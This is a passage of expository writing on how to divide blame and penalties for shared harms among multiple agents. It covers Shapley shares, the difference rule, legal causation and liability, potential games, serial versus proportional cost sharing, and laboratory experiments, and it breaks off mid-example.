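
Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the methods in two small simulations. In the first, one agent steers across a grid with dangerous squares, and a second agent can override it for a small penalty. The second agent plans its interventions using a model of the first, and performs best when that model is accurate. A method that rewards good performance should therefore blame the second agent least when its model is accurate. The marginal contribution and average participation methods met this criterion, but the Shapley share and the Banzhaf index did not.

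In the second simulation, four agents keep making the same poor choice, and some minimum number of them must change for the result to improve. When any single agent could have fixed the problem, the marginal contribution method assigned each agent the full shortfall, so the total blame was four times the shortfall. When at least two had to change, it assigned no blame. The Shapley shares always added up to the shortfall. Average participation assigned less blame as more agents had to change together. If all four have to change, only one of the fifteen possible groups of agents could have improved the result, so by its formula the method assigns a fifteenth of the shortfall.

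A designer may also have to estimate the agents' policies from limited records. Applying the Shapley formula to the best estimate typically gave an agent more blame than it deserved, and the excess grew as uncertainty increased. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore developed versions that give each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence, following William Blackstone's principle that punishing an innocent person is worse than letting several guilty people go free. These versions never blamed an agent too much, but they left more of the shortfall unassigned, which weakens the incentive to do better. Methods that assigned more total blame were generally more sensitive to estimation errors.

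All these methods base an agent's share of the blame only on results, which can go against common ideas of responsibility. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a driver who ignores a stop sign but could not have prevented the crash that follows. The other driver kept to the speed limit but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. Judged only by results, the second driver deserves more of the blame.

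## Harms that only a combination of agents causes or prevents

With a threshold harm, each of three robots blocking a corridor may add nothing to the harm, because the other two would have blocked it anyway. The rules described so far treat this case very differently from one another, and the rule with the correct marginal incentives can do worse.

### The corridor with three robots

Suppose a harm of 100 occurs whenever two or more of the three robots use the corridor. Each robot gains 20 by using it and nothing by waiting. Welfare is highest, at 20, when only one robot uses it. A robot outside the corridor receives no penalty under the difference rule or Shapley shares, but under full charge it receives a penalty for the whole harm, like the other robots.

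| Robots in the corridor | Harm | Welfare | Each user keeps: difference rule | Full charge | Shapley shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | −60 | −80 | −80 | −30 |
| 3 | 100 | −40 | 20 | −80 | −13.3 |

If all three robots are in the corridor, the difference rule with absence as the baseline gives each a penalty of 100 − 100 = 0, because the other two would have caused the same harm without it. Each robot gets 20 by staying and nothing by leaving, so all three staying is an equilibrium, with a welfare of −40.

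Under full charge, each robot is penalized 100 and ends up with −80. A robot that left would still be penalized 100, because the other two would still block the corridor, and it would also lose the 20 it gains by staying. So all three stay here too, and the penalties total 300 without changing what any robot does.

A robot's Shapley share is the harm it adds when the robots join one by one, averaged over the six possible orders. The harm appears when the second robot joins, and each robot is second in two of the six orders, so its share is 2/6 × 100 = 33.3. This exceeds the 20 it gains, so one robot leaves. The remaining two then have shares of 50 each, so another leaves. The last robot has no penalty and stays. A robot that came back would take a penalty of 50 to gain 20, so the two that left stay out, which is the optimum.

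The difference rule and full charge fail here because they match each robot's incentive to the effect of its own choice on welfare. When one of the three robots leaves, welfare falls from −40 to −60, and it recovers only when another leaves, so neither rule gives a robot reason to leave first. Shapley shares do. The proportional and serial rules produce the same shares in this example, so they work equally well. An equal split among all three robots does not work, because a robot that left would still pay a third of the penalty.

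### What the corridor result depends on

The Shapley share deters robots from using a full corridor only if the gain from using it is small. If each robot gained 40, a share of 33.3 would not make any of them leave. Welfare would then be 20, compared with 40 if only one robot used the corridor.

More generally, suppose n robots gain g each, and a harm of H begins once k of them are in the corridor. Under Shapley shares, a full corridor is an equilibrium if g is more than H/n, but it is better overall than stopping just short of the threshold only if g is more than H/(n − k + 1). In the example, these limits are 33.3 and 50. When g is between them, the robots can remain in a full corridor even though stopping short of the threshold would be better overall. The gap between the limits widens as k rises. If the harm requires all three robots, the upper limit is 100. The difference rule then works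 well, because each robot in a full corridor receives a penalty of 100 and one of them leaves.

Under the difference rule, the bad equilibrium also holds only if the robots are fairly sure what the others will do. Suppose a robot expects each of the others to use the corridor with probability q. Its own choice affects whether the harm occurs only if exactly one of the others uses the corridor, so its expected charge is 100 × 2q(1 − q). This is below 20 only if q is less than about 0.11 or more than about 0.89. Robots that still choose at random would expect a charge of 50 and stay out. The Shapley result assumes that the robots leave one at a time. If all three react at once, they all leave, find the corridor empty and all return.

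### When any one agent could prevent the harm

In the opposite case, one agent is enough to prevent the harm. Suppose a spill in the corridor causes a harm of 100 unless at least one of the three robots stops to clean it, and a robot that stops loses 20. If none of them cleans, each could have prevented the whole harm. With cleaning as the baseline, the difference rule therefore gives each robot a penalty of 100. The total of 300 is too high because it counts the same harm three times.

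The incentive is correct, though. If no other robot cleans, a robot loses 20 by cleaning and 100 by leaving the spill, so it cleans. The others then don't clean, because they would lose 20 for no benefit. Splitting the 100 equally would weaken this incentive. If a robot lost 40 by cleaning, each would prefer its 33.3 share of the penalty, and the spill would stay.

But the charges do not determine who cleans. If the costs were 20, 50 and 90, the robot with the cost of 90 might clean, since 90 is less than 100 and the others would leave the spill to it. If the robots can't see each other, three identical robots with a cost of 20 have an equilibrium in which each neglects the spill with probability q, where 100q² = 20. This makes q about 0.45 and the chance that nobody cleans 9 per cent. With ten robots, that chance rises to 17 per cent.

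#### Redundant systems

Engineers build redundancy into systems so that one failure doesn't stop everything, and this creates the same problem for the agents that maintain them. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, gave each of four deteriorating components its own agent. They varied how many components had to work, from all four to any one, and compared the agents' costs with those of a near-optimal central plan. The average excess cost was 0.3% when all four had to work and 10.3% when one was enough. (In units of cost the gap grew less, from about 2 to about 5, because the redundant system was much cheaper to run.)

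Value-decomposition methods did particularly badly in the redundant system. These methods calculate the team's value from a separate value for each agent. The simplest adds these values together, and a more flexible one requires only that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. The better of the two finished 12.5% above the central plan, compared with 6.3% for the best decentralised method.

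Bhustali and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a game in which two components have failed and two agents each decide whether to repair one. Suppose a repair costs 20 and a system failure costs 100. If the system needs only one working component, a repair saves a net 80 when the other agent does nothing and wastes 20 when the other agent also repairs. An additive method assigns a single value to an agent's repair, whatever the other agent does, and the best fit is the average, 30. Both agents therefore repair, and one repair is wasted. If the system needs both components, a repair wastes 20 when the other agent does nothing and saves a net 80 when the other agent also repairs. The average is again 30, so the method can't distinguish a spare component from an essential one.

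This calculation weights every combination of actions equally, unlike real training, so it explains the direction of the result but not its size. Sharing information didn't solve the problem either, since agents that saw everything but chose their actions separately still had an excess cost of about 6.8%.

Methods that apply the difference rule to teams of language models, such as the one in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, can also fail to reward good work when it is redundant. If two reviewing agents find the same mistake, neither gets credit for it.

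### D++ and imagined partners

Sometimes several agents have to act together to prevent a harm. Suppose a fallen shelf causes a harm of 30 until three robots lift it. A robot that arrives alone doesn't change the harm, so the difference rule gives it no reward. The team therefore won't learn to lift the shelf unless three robots happen to try at the same moment.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues designed a reward called D++ for this situation. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, describe how it works. It imagines n extra copies of agent i and divides the improvement among them:

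D++(i, n) = [G(with n copies of agent i added) − G(as things are)] / n,

where G is the group's reward. A robot alone at the shelf would need two copies, so it receives 30/2 = 15. Once a real partner arrives, one copy is enough and the reward rises to 30. The algorithm keeps the ordinary difference reward if that is at least as large as D++ with the full number of partners. Otherwise it adds copies one at a time until the reward rises.

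Imagined copies of an agent don't help if the task needs different kinds of robot. Dixit and colleagues therefore let agents learn which types of partner to imagine. In simulations with ten rovers, where a site counted only if three rovers of the right types observed it, this method did over 40% better than choosing the types at random. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) instead rewards agents for coordinated exploration in tasks that need close timing. The benefit was larger when there was only one site to find, which is when rewards are scarcest.

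D++ does not always give agents the correct marginal incentives. A robot might wait at the shelf for a credit of 15 that assumes partners who are not there, when it could have prevented a harm of 10 by itself elsewhere. D++ is therefore probably best used early in training, while the agents are still discovering what they can do together.

If it were used as a penalty in the corridor, a lone robot with one imagined copy would be penalized 100 for a harm that had not happened, and would leave a corridor that is safe for one. When three robots are already there, imagining more changes nothing, so they would receive no penalty. To deter them, the designer has to imagine fewer robots, as in the Shapley share.

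### Causes that were not necessary

The usual "but-for" test in court has the same problem as the difference rule. It counts an act as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) discuss a standard example in which two careless campers each start a fire. The fires merge and destroy a lodge that either would have destroyed alone. Applied strictly, the test clears both campers. In another of their examples, three people lean on a parked car and wreck it, although no one person's push is necessary or sufficient. Any two pushes are therefore enough, just as any two robots are enough to block the corridor.

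The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a broader test, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of acts that was sufficient for the harm. Any two of the three people leaning on the car form such a set, and each is necessary to it, so all three are causes. This test identifies who is a cause but not how much each should pay. Ferey and Dehez use the Shapley share for that, which gives a third to each person at the car and half to each camper. They explicitly set deterrence aside. Their shares deter the robots in the corridor example, but only because the gain from using the corridor is small.

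When wrongdoers act one after another, an earlier act can make a later harm possible. Suppose a driver injures a pedestrian, causing a harm of 40, and a surgeon's mistake during the treatment adds 60. If the driver is counted first, the driver adds 40 and the surgeon 60. If the surgeon is counted first, the surgeon adds nothing, because the mistake could not have happened without the injury, and the driver adds 100. The Shapley value averages the two orders, giving the driver a share of 70 and the surgeon 30. The driver bears the first 40 alone, and the two split the other 60 equally.

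*Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) compares this with the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. The Restatement first divides the harm by causation, then divides what remains by responsibility. The paper shows that a weighted Shapley share does the same. If the surgeon's fault counts three times as much as the driver's, the surgeon pays 45 of the last 60 and the driver pays 55 in total. The surgeon never pays for the original injury, whatever the weights. *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) proves that weighted shares always give a judgment that no group of wrongdoers can object to, and that every such judgment corresponds to some set of weights.

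These shares give the surgeon too little incentive to avoid the mistake, which adds 60 to the harm but leads to a charge of only 30 or 45. The difference rule would charge the surgeon 60 and the driver 100, a total of 160, which is 60 more than the victim lost.

### The blame of a group

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, consider 100 fishermen on a lake where all the fish die if ten or more people overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all do. No fisherman could have saved the fish by holding back alone, so a measure of blame based on each person's individual influence assigns everyone almost none.

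Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with what groups could have done. For each alternative that a group could have brought about, they calculate

(reduction in the probability of the harm) × (B − extra cost) / B,

where B sets how much the cost matters. The group's blame is the highest value this takes. The extra cost includes the effort of coordinating. If the fishermen have no common language, their blame as a group is close to zero, but if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing, it is high. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the blame of the whole group by the Shapley formula, a choice they base on Young's theorem about strong monotonicity.

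Suppose that all three robots are in the corridor and that coordinating costs nothing. One robot can't prevent the harm alone, so its blame as a group of one is 0. Any two robots can, so the blame of any pair, or of all three together, is 1. Each robot's share is one third.

Blame depends heavily on costs and beliefs in Friedenberg and Halpern's example of a seven-member committee that fails to pass a good bill. One member who voted no thought that each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that the members could raise these chances by pressuring each other. If all seven had done so, the bill's chance of passing would have risen by 0.453. Adjusted for cost, the group's blame is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost her 500 instead of 2,000, her blame would have been 0.120. If the pressure had been less effective, the group's blame would have fallen to 0.317, but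 hers would have risen slightly to 0.079, because her own vote would have mattered more.

Basing penalties on a measure like this is risky. Agents get less blame when coordination is difficult, so a firm could reduce its robots' blame by building them unable to communicate. Friedenberg and Halpern allow society's view of reasonable beliefs and costs to replace the agent's own, which would help. They also mention the philosopher David Cooper's objection that blame can't always be divided among a group's members, just as nobody can say how much of a stew's flavour comes from each ingredient. That may well be true of moral blame, but a designer who wants to change the agents' behaviour still has to choose a penalty for each one.

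### When some wrongdoers cannot pay

Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect compensation for the whole harm from any one of the wrongdoers, who can usually recover part of it from the others. Under several-only liability, each wrongdoer owes only its own share. American law applies joint and several liability to medical malpractice and price fixing, among other cases, as *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* describes.

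*Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) compares the two systems using a model of two firms that dump waste at one landfill, where harm is convex and each firm's share is proportional to its waste. If the firms are liable whether or not they were careless, and both can pay, the two systems give the same result. Both firms dump too much, for the same reason as under the proportional rule discussed earlier.

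The systems differ if a firm is liable only when it dumps more than the socially optimal amount. Under joint liability, a firm that exceeds this amount while the other complies pays for all of the extra harm, so both comply. Under several-only liability, it pays only a fraction, because the victim can't collect the share assigned to the firm that complied. Joint liability avoids the conflict between balance and incentives because firms that comply pay nothing and the victims bear the remaining harm. But the court has to know the optimal amount and see how much each firm dumped.

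Bankruptcy changes the comparison again. Suppose two firms each gain 12a − a² from activity level a, together cause harm of (a_1 + a_2)²/4, and are liable whether or not they were careless. Firm 1 has no assets that a court could take, so it ignores the harm and chooses activity level 6, which maximizes its own gain. Firm 2 can take its liability into account when choosing its activity level, or it can also choose 6, gain 36 and lose all its assets.

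Under joint liability, firm 2 would have to pay the full harm. Its best response is an activity of 3.6, which leaves it with 7.2. It prefers bankruptcy if its assets are worth less than 36 − 7.2 = 28.8. Under several-only liability, it would choose an activity of 4.2 and keep 22.05, so it prefers bankruptcy only if its assets are worth less than 13.95.

| Assets of firm 2 | Its activity under joint liability | Welfare | Its activity under several-only liability | Welfare |
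| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 13.95 | 6 | 36 | 6 | 36 |
| 13.95 to 28.8 | 6 | 36 | 4.2 | 42.75 |
| Above 28.8 | 3.6 | 43.2 | 4.2 | 42.75 |

Joint liability is better when the remaining firm is rich and worse when it has moderate assets. In the middle row, one firm's inability to pay makes the other behave as if it could not pay either, which Kornhauser and Revesz call a "domino" effect. They conclude that neither system is always better. If three firms rent robots to a warehouse and one is a shell company, the operator could avoid the problem by requiring a deposit or insurance before the robots start work.

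### Dividing by cause or by ability to prevent

The fishermen's blame depends on what groups of them could have done instead, unlike the campers' shares, which depend on what each camper did. *Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the fishermen's approach to road crashes. For each moment before a crash, the method has a group of vehicles switch to the safest actions available while the others do what they actually did. From the next moment on, every vehicle drives as safely as possible. The Shapley formula then divides the result among the vehicles. The paper tests the method on three real crashes rebuilt in a driving simulator.

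If the safest action is to stay away, Shapley shares based on the harm robots cause are identical to those based on their ability to prevent it. A robot adds as much harm by joining a group as it removes by leaving it, so averaging over all orders of joining gives the same number as averaging over all orders of leaving.

Dividing the penalty by cause and dividing it by ability to prevent the harm give different results when an agent could have prevented a harm it did nothing to cause. Suppose robot A spills oil, which causes a harm of 100, and robot B passes with a mop but doesn't stop. If the penalty is divided by cause, A receives all 100. If it is divided by ability, each robot receives 50, because either could have prevented the harm.

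Dividing by ability is better if B loses less by acting than A does. Suppose A could avoid the spill only by slowing down, and would lose 80 by doing so, while B could clean up the spill and lose 5. If A bears the whole harm, it slows down and the group loses 80. If each is responsible for 50, A keeps its speed, B cleans up and the group loses 5. This fits the economist Ronald Coase's argument that harm is symmetric. Ferey and Dehez summarise him as arguing that asking who caused a harm is misleading if the aim is to maximise welfare, and that what matters is which activity should give way.

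One argument for dividing the penalty by cause is fairness, since a robot that did no damage receives no penalty. Dividing by cause also requires less information, because the designer doesn't have to work out the best thing every agent could have done, which is difficult in traffic and harder still for agents with many possible actions. Penalizing agents for what they could have prevented also discourages their owners from making them more capable. For example, the firm that owns robot B can avoid the penalty of 5 by removing B's mop, and A will then slow down, losing 80. This problem matters mainly for fines, because a designer who trains both robots also decides which of them carries a mop.

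## Checking where self-interested and learning agents settle

Even if a rule for dividing the penalty gives every agent the correct incentive at the optimum, the group may not settle there. The rule may produce several equilibria, none at all, or one that the agents never find.

Suppose two robots must each use one of two identical corridors. Robot A leaks oil and causes a harm of 10 on its own, while robot B causes a harm of 2. If they use the same corridor, B spreads some of the oil and the harm is 14. The operator splits the harm in each corridor equally among the robots there. Robot A's penalty is 10 alone and 7 next to B, so it joins B. Robot B's penalty is 2 alone and 7 next to A, so it moves to the other corridor, and A follows. There is no equilibrium, although keeping the robots apart would obviously be best. (If each robot picked a corridor at random, neither could lower its average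 penalty by choosing differently, but they would meet half the time.)

### Potential games

A potential game can't have such cycles. In these games there is a single function P(a), the potential, that changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action:

u_i(a_i′, a_−i) − u_i(a) = P(a_i′, a_−i) − P(a).

Under the difference rule, welfare W is the potential, because the correct marginal incentive makes an agent's payoff change by exactly as much as W when that agent changes its action. If agents take turns and move only when they gain, every move raises welfare, so the group never returns to an earlier joint action. If the number of joint actions is finite, the moves must eventually stop at one where no agent can gain by moving alone. When the two robots share a corridor, the difference rule gives A a penalty of 12 and B a penalty of 4. Either robot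 would reduce its penalty by 2 by leaving, and total harm would also fall by 2. Once they are apart, neither has a reason to move.

The joint action with the highest welfare is always an equilibrium of this kind, but the agents may stop at a worse one, as the three robots did in the corridor with a threshold harm. *The Worst-Case Efficiency of Cost Sharing Methods in Resource Allocation Games* (Harks and Miller, 2011) gives conditions that rule this out. If harm is smooth and convex and the agents' benefits are concave, every equilibrium under the difference rule with absence as the baseline is optimal. Welfare is then smooth and concave, so a group of agents can raise it only if at least one of them can raise it alone. This also holds when agents spread their activity over many shared resources, such as the roads of a network.

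The argument about rising welfare assumes that agents move one at a time. In the running example, an agent's best activity under the difference rule is 3 minus half of what the other two do together. If all three start at 0 and respond at once, they alternate forever between 3 and 0, and welfare is zero at both points. If they take turns instead, welfare after each of the first four moves is 18, 22.5, 23.6 and 26.2, approaching 27. If all three move at once but only halfway to their best activity, they go straight from 0 to the optimum of 1.5. Learning agents usually adjust gradually, so endless alternation is an extreme case, but large steps could produce similar swings.

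### Rules that guarantee an equilibrium

*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) identifies which dividing rules guarantee an equilibrium in games like the one with two corridors. In these games, each agent chooses which resources to use. The harm at a resource depends on who uses it, and only its users share that harm. The total harm is the sum over all resources. Resources with the same harm function must have the same dividing rule.

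To state the theorem, we split the harm in a corridor into pieces. Each robot has a piece for the harm it causes alone, each pair has a piece for the extra harm when both are present, and so on for larger groups. Here A's piece is 10, B's is 2, and the pair's is 14 − 10 − 2 = 2. The Shapley value divides each piece equally among the members of its group, so A's share is 11 and B's is 3. A weighted Shapley value divides each piece in proportion to fixed weights, one for each agent. A generalised weighted Shapley value can also rank the agents in classes, and each piece is then divided only among the group members in the highest-ranked class present in that group.

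By the theorem, a rule guarantees an equilibrium in every game with the given harm functions if and only if it is a generalised weighted Shapley value of some harm function, which need not be the actual harm. For example, if we double the piece of every pair and triple that of every trio, the Shapley shares of this inflated harm are the charges under the difference rule. The pair's piece becomes 4, so A's charge is 12 and B's is 4, as before. But if the shares must also balance, the function has to be the actual harm.

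One half of the theorem follows from a potential function. With equal weights, a corridor's potential is the sum, over every group whose members are all in the corridor, of the group's piece divided by its number of members. An agent that arrives raises this sum by its Shapley share, so any move that lowers the agent's penalty lowers the total over all corridors by the same amount. The total is 13 when the two robots share a corridor and 12 when they don't, and moving away lowers either robot's penalty by 1. With unequal weights, the two changes differ only by a scale factor for each agent.

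The other half of the result, that only generalised weighted Shapley values guarantee an equilibrium, is harder to prove. With two robots and two identical corridors, there is no equilibrium if one robot's penalty is smaller when they share a corridor and the other's is smaller when they use different ones, so a rule that allows this combination cannot guarantee one. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues construct a sequence of counterexamples, each adding a condition that the rule must meet, until only the generalised weighted Shapley values remain. These all produce potential games, up to scaling by the weights, so a designer gains nothing by looking for a rule that guarantees an equilibrium without a potential.

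The theorem covers both costs and revenues, so it applies to penalties. Its payoffs consist only of the shares, but a game with a potential still has one if each agent also receives a private benefit that depends only on its own choice. The theorem concerns rules that guarantee an equilibrium in every game of the class, so a designer who knows the layout of the corridors may find that another rule works there. An equal split among the users is safe whenever harm depends only on how many agents are present, because it then equals the Shapley share. The theorem doesn't cover agents that choose an amount of activity, which is the setting of the serial rule. It also doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium is a good one or that the agents will find it.

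### The single equilibrium of the serial rule

Moulin and Shenker proved that when agents choose amounts and harm is convex, the game under the serial rule has a unique equilibrium and is also dominance solvable. An action is dominated if some other action is better whatever the other agents do. In a dominance solvable game, repeatedly removing dominated actions, including those that become dominated after earlier removals, leaves a single joint action.

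It works because an agent's share doesn't depend on how far larger users exceed its level. In the earlier example with unequal agents, the smaller one does best at an activity of 1 as long as the larger one's activity is at least 1. Once the smaller agent's activity is fixed, the larger agent settles at 2.5. When there are more agents, they settle in order from the smallest to the largest. Moulin and Shenker also showed that no group can gain by leaving the equilibrium together.

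This makes the serial rule much more stable when agents respond simultaneously. If the three agents in the running example start at 0, they jump to 3, then go to 1.5 and stay there. Any number of such agents follows the same pattern, but the final level depends on how many there are. Under the proportional rule, three agents go from 0 to 3, 1.5, 2.25 and 1.875, slowly approaching 2. Five or more agents alternate between 0 and 3 forever.

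Moulin and Shenker claim that the serial rule is the only smooth rule that has a unique equilibrium for all preferences in a very wide range. For many of those preferences, the proportional rule also has a unique equilibrium. Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden show that, with the squared harm and benefits that level off, the proportional rule and all its mixtures with the serial rule have one.

The serial rule works less well when harms are concave. *Monotonic Preference Aggregation Mechanisms for Buying a Shareable Resource* (Kamble and Walrand, 2018) summarises results for activities measured in whole units. Among rules that add up marginal harms as activity grows from zero, only those that bring in the agents one after another, each at its full level, still lead to an equilibrium that no group can improve on. If each agent decides only whether to take part, any rule leads to such an equilibrium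 as long as no agent's share rises when others join.

### Learners that see only their own results

Dominance helps an agent that can compare two actions while everyone else behaves the same way. A simple learner can't do this, because the others may change what they do between its trials. Friedman and Shenker (1998), in *Learning and Implementation on the Internet*, argued that the usual predictions of game theory therefore don't apply to computers on a network, which know very little about each other and adjust at very different speeds.

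Friedman and Shenker used a stricter comparison, in which one action "overwhelms" another if its worst possible payoff is at least as high as the other's best. Such a difference shows up however the other agents behave in the meantime. They proved that all learners meeting a few reasonable conditions end up with the actions that survive repeated elimination of overwhelmed ones. This elimination leaves a single joint action under the serial rule, but generally not under the proportional rule.

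A laboratory game in *An experimental study of serial and average cost pricing mechanisms* (Chen, 2003) illustrates the difference. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 12 and share a cost equal to the square of the total. One player gains 16.1 per unit. The table gives the range of that player's payoff across the other player's possible choices.

| Player's choice | Serial rule | Proportional rule |
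| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 32.4 to 41.4 | 0.4 to 44.4 |
| 12 | −94.8 to 26.2 | −94.8 to 37.2 |

Choosing 4 is better than choosing 12 under both rules, whatever the other player does. A player who tries each number once will always discover this under the serial rule, but under the proportional rule they will wrongly conclude that 12 is better if they try 12 when the other player's number is low and 4 when it is high.

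People who know little about a game do seem to have difficulty reaching its equilibrium. In *An experiment on learning with limited information*, Friedman, Shor and colleagues (2004) found little evidence that play converged to the equilibrium of a dominance-solvable market game in which rival firms sell similar products.

### Laboratory tests of the serial and proportional rules

Chen compared the serial rule and the proportional rule (called average-cost pricing in this literature) with 484 participants. The second player gained 20.1 per unit. The equilibrium was 4 and 6 under the serial rule, and 4 and 8 under the proportional rule.

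In the first condition, participants had a table of all the payoffs and played eight rounds, each with a new partner. By the last round, 88.6% chose the equilibrium action under the serial rule and 80.9% under the proportional rule, but this difference was not significant. Groups earned about 84% of the best possible total under the serial rule and 81% under the proportional rule. This difference was significant, but the equilibrium totals differ by about as much, at 88% and 84% of the best possible.

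The other four conditions imitated computers on a network. Participants played 150 rounds and learned only their own payoffs, not how these depended on anyone else's choice. In two of these conditions, the player with the higher gain could change their choice only every five rounds. For those two, Chen defined equilibrium play as the choices that theory predicts if the slower player leads. These are the same as before under the serial rule, but 2 and 12 under the proportional rule.

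| Condition | Equilibrium play, serial | Equilibrium play, proportional | Share of best earnings, serial | Share of best earnings, proportional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New partner each round | 56% | 16% | 80% | 63% |
| Same partner throughout | 67% | 22% | 80% | 62% |
| New partners, one player slower | 53% | 5% | 79% | 67% |
| Same partner, one player slower | 54% | 9% | 79% | 70% |

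All these differences between the rules were significant. With so little information, the serial rule did almost as well as with a full payoff table, while groups under the proportional rule lost a lot of money. In Chen's simulations with other benefit and cost functions, learners usually settled faster under the serial rule, but its advantage in earnings depended on the functions.

*Congestion allocation for distributed networks* (Chen, Razzolini and Turocy, 2007) reports a harder test than the two-player case. In it, 240 students played 50 rounds in groups of four, with new groups each round. The four members of a group gained 48, 54, 58 and 60 per unit, and each chose a whole number from 0 to 20. The serial rule has one equilibrium here, at 6, 7, 8 and 9. The proportional rule would also have only one if participants could choose fractions, but with whole numbers it has 19, all with the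 same total of 44.

With full information, 50% of choices matched the equilibrium under the serial rule and 23% under the proportional rule, even though up to three numbers counted as a match for each player under the proportional rule. When participants saw only their own payoffs, the figures fell to 19% and 16%, and the difference between the rules was only weakly significant. Choices were still clearly closer to equilibrium under the serial rule, with an average distance of 2.9 units compared with 3.9 under the proportional rule. With this limited information, the players with the lowest gains settled fastest under the serial rule, as Moulin and Shenker's argument predicts, but there was no such order under the proportional rule.

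Earnings differed more. With full information, they were 85% of the best possible welfare under the serial rule and 62% under the proportional rule. With limited information, they were 75% and 55%. These figures include fixed payments that Chen and colleagues added to make total earnings at equilibrium about equal under the two rules, so the gap comes from how well participants found an equilibrium. Without these payments, the serial equilibrium would be worth 770 and the proportional one 568, out of a possible 881, so the serial rule's advantage in this game was larger than the earnings suggest.

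Both experiments used human participants, the squared cost, and benefits proportional to activity. But the explanation for the result is about how much a learner can infer from its own payoffs, which should matter at least as much for simple learning programs.

### Worst-case efficiency

Even if the agents reach an equilibrium, it could lose welfare. The earlier comparison of the proportional and serial rules gives their worst cases for the squared harm. Assuming that benefits are concave, Harks and Miller cover more harm functions and add two other rules. One is the difference rule, which they call incremental cost sharing. The other charges the marginal harm for every unit of activity.

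| Rule | Condition on harm | Guaranteed share of best possible welfare | With 10 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference rule, baseline absence | Smooth and convex | All of it | 100% |
| Marginal harm as a price | Squared harm | 2/3 | 67% |
| Marginal harm as a price | Marginal harm is convex | 4/(3 + √(5 + 4n)) | 41% |
| Serial | Squared harm | About 2/ln n for large n | 47% |
| Proportional | Average harm per unit is convex | 4/(n + 3) | 31% |
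| Proportional | Smooth and convex | 1/n | 10% |

The price based on marginal harm falls short because large agents can lower it by working less. This rule does better when agents are similar. If all n are identical and marginal harm is convex, it guarantees 2n/(2n + 1), or 95% with ten agents. Under the proportional rule, having ten identical agents raises the guarantee only from 31% to 33%.

Hervé Moulin's earlier comparison, *The price of anarchy of serial, average and incremental cost sharing* (2008), contains the first proofs of the proportional and serial results for the squared harm. "Price of anarchy" is the usual name for the worst ratio between equilibrium welfare and the best possible. Moulin's figures for the difference rule are lower than Harks and Miller's because Moulin counts only what the agents keep after paying their shares. In the running example, welfare under the difference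 rule is 27, but the agents keep only 13.5, so the rule would score 50% on Moulin's measure. Moulin's measure is the right one if the surplus is wasted, but Harks and Miller's is better if the penalties are only a training signal or a treasury makes good use of the money.

### Shapley payments under a fixed budget

In games where agents share whatever harm or value they create, Shapley shares guarantee an equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues found that this guarantee fails when a platform divides a fixed budget among the contributors who take part, in proportion to their Shapley shares of the value they create together. They construct a case that has no equilibrium, even though every contributor's private cost is tiny compared with the budget.

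This is compatible with the theorem of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues. The platform pays out B whatever the value is. The Shapley division of a constant sum would be an equal split, so dividing B according to shares of the value is a different rule.

Payments based on each contributor's marginal contribution do guarantee an equilibrium. Contributor i receives

B × [v(S) − v(S without i)] / v(S),

and takes part if this exceeds c_i. Rearranging the inequality gives

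v(S) × (1 − c_i/B) > v(S without i).

So joining is profitable exactly when it raises the product of v(S) and the factors (1 − c_j/B) of everyone taking part. This product is a weaker kind of potential that still rules out cycles, because it moves in the same direction as the contributor's payoff, though not by the same amount.

The result requires that no contributor reduces the total value and that each adds less as more take part. If private costs are also small compared with the budget, every equilibrium achieves at least about half of the best value the budget could buy. No deterministic rule that ignores private costs can guarantee more than half. Finding an equilibrium can take a very long time, though, because the number of improving moves may grow exponentially with the number of contributors.

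Learning agents may get acceptable results under Shapley payments even if they never settle on a stable outcome. A no-regret learner does about as well over time as it would have done with its best fixed choice. Anagnostides and colleagues show that groups of such learners also reach about half of the best value on average, including under Shapley payments.

One can apply the result to harm by paying robots from a fixed budget to stay out of the corridor, so that the value they create is the harm they prevent. With three robots and a harm of N², the first robot to leave prevents 5, the second 3 and the third 1. The guarantee holds because each departure prevents less harm than the one before. With a concave harm, each departure prevents more than the one before, and the guarantee no longer applies. With a threshold at two robots, the first to leave prevents nothing and receives nothing. Once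 two have left, the formula credits each with preventing the whole harm and would pay out the budget twice.

Suppose the operator instead fines each robot in the corridor according to the same formula, with harm in place of value and a fixed sum B in place of the budget. If every robot gains less than B from using the corridor, the same algebra shows that an equilibrium exists. But a robot that enters alone is responsible for all of the harm, so it pays all of B, however small the harm is. An empty corridor is therefore always an equilibrium, even if a single robot would gain far more than the harm it caused.

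## Guarding against false reports, split identities and collusion

Firms often supply the information that determines their fines, such as how many robots they run and how much each robot does. A firm can lower its fine without reducing harm by falsifying this information or making a deal with other firms.

### False reports about benefits

A designer who decides which agents may work needs to know what their work is worth. This isn't necessary if the designer only charges agents for harm, because each agent then compares its own benefit with its share of the penalty. Suppose three firms each want to send one robot into the corridor, where N robots cause a harm of N², and the trips are worth 8, 6 and 4. The operator asks each firm for its value and admits the group with the highest reported welfare. If the firms tell the truth, the operator admits robots 1 and 2, and welfare is 14 − 4 = 10.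 Admitting all three would give 18 − 9 = 9.

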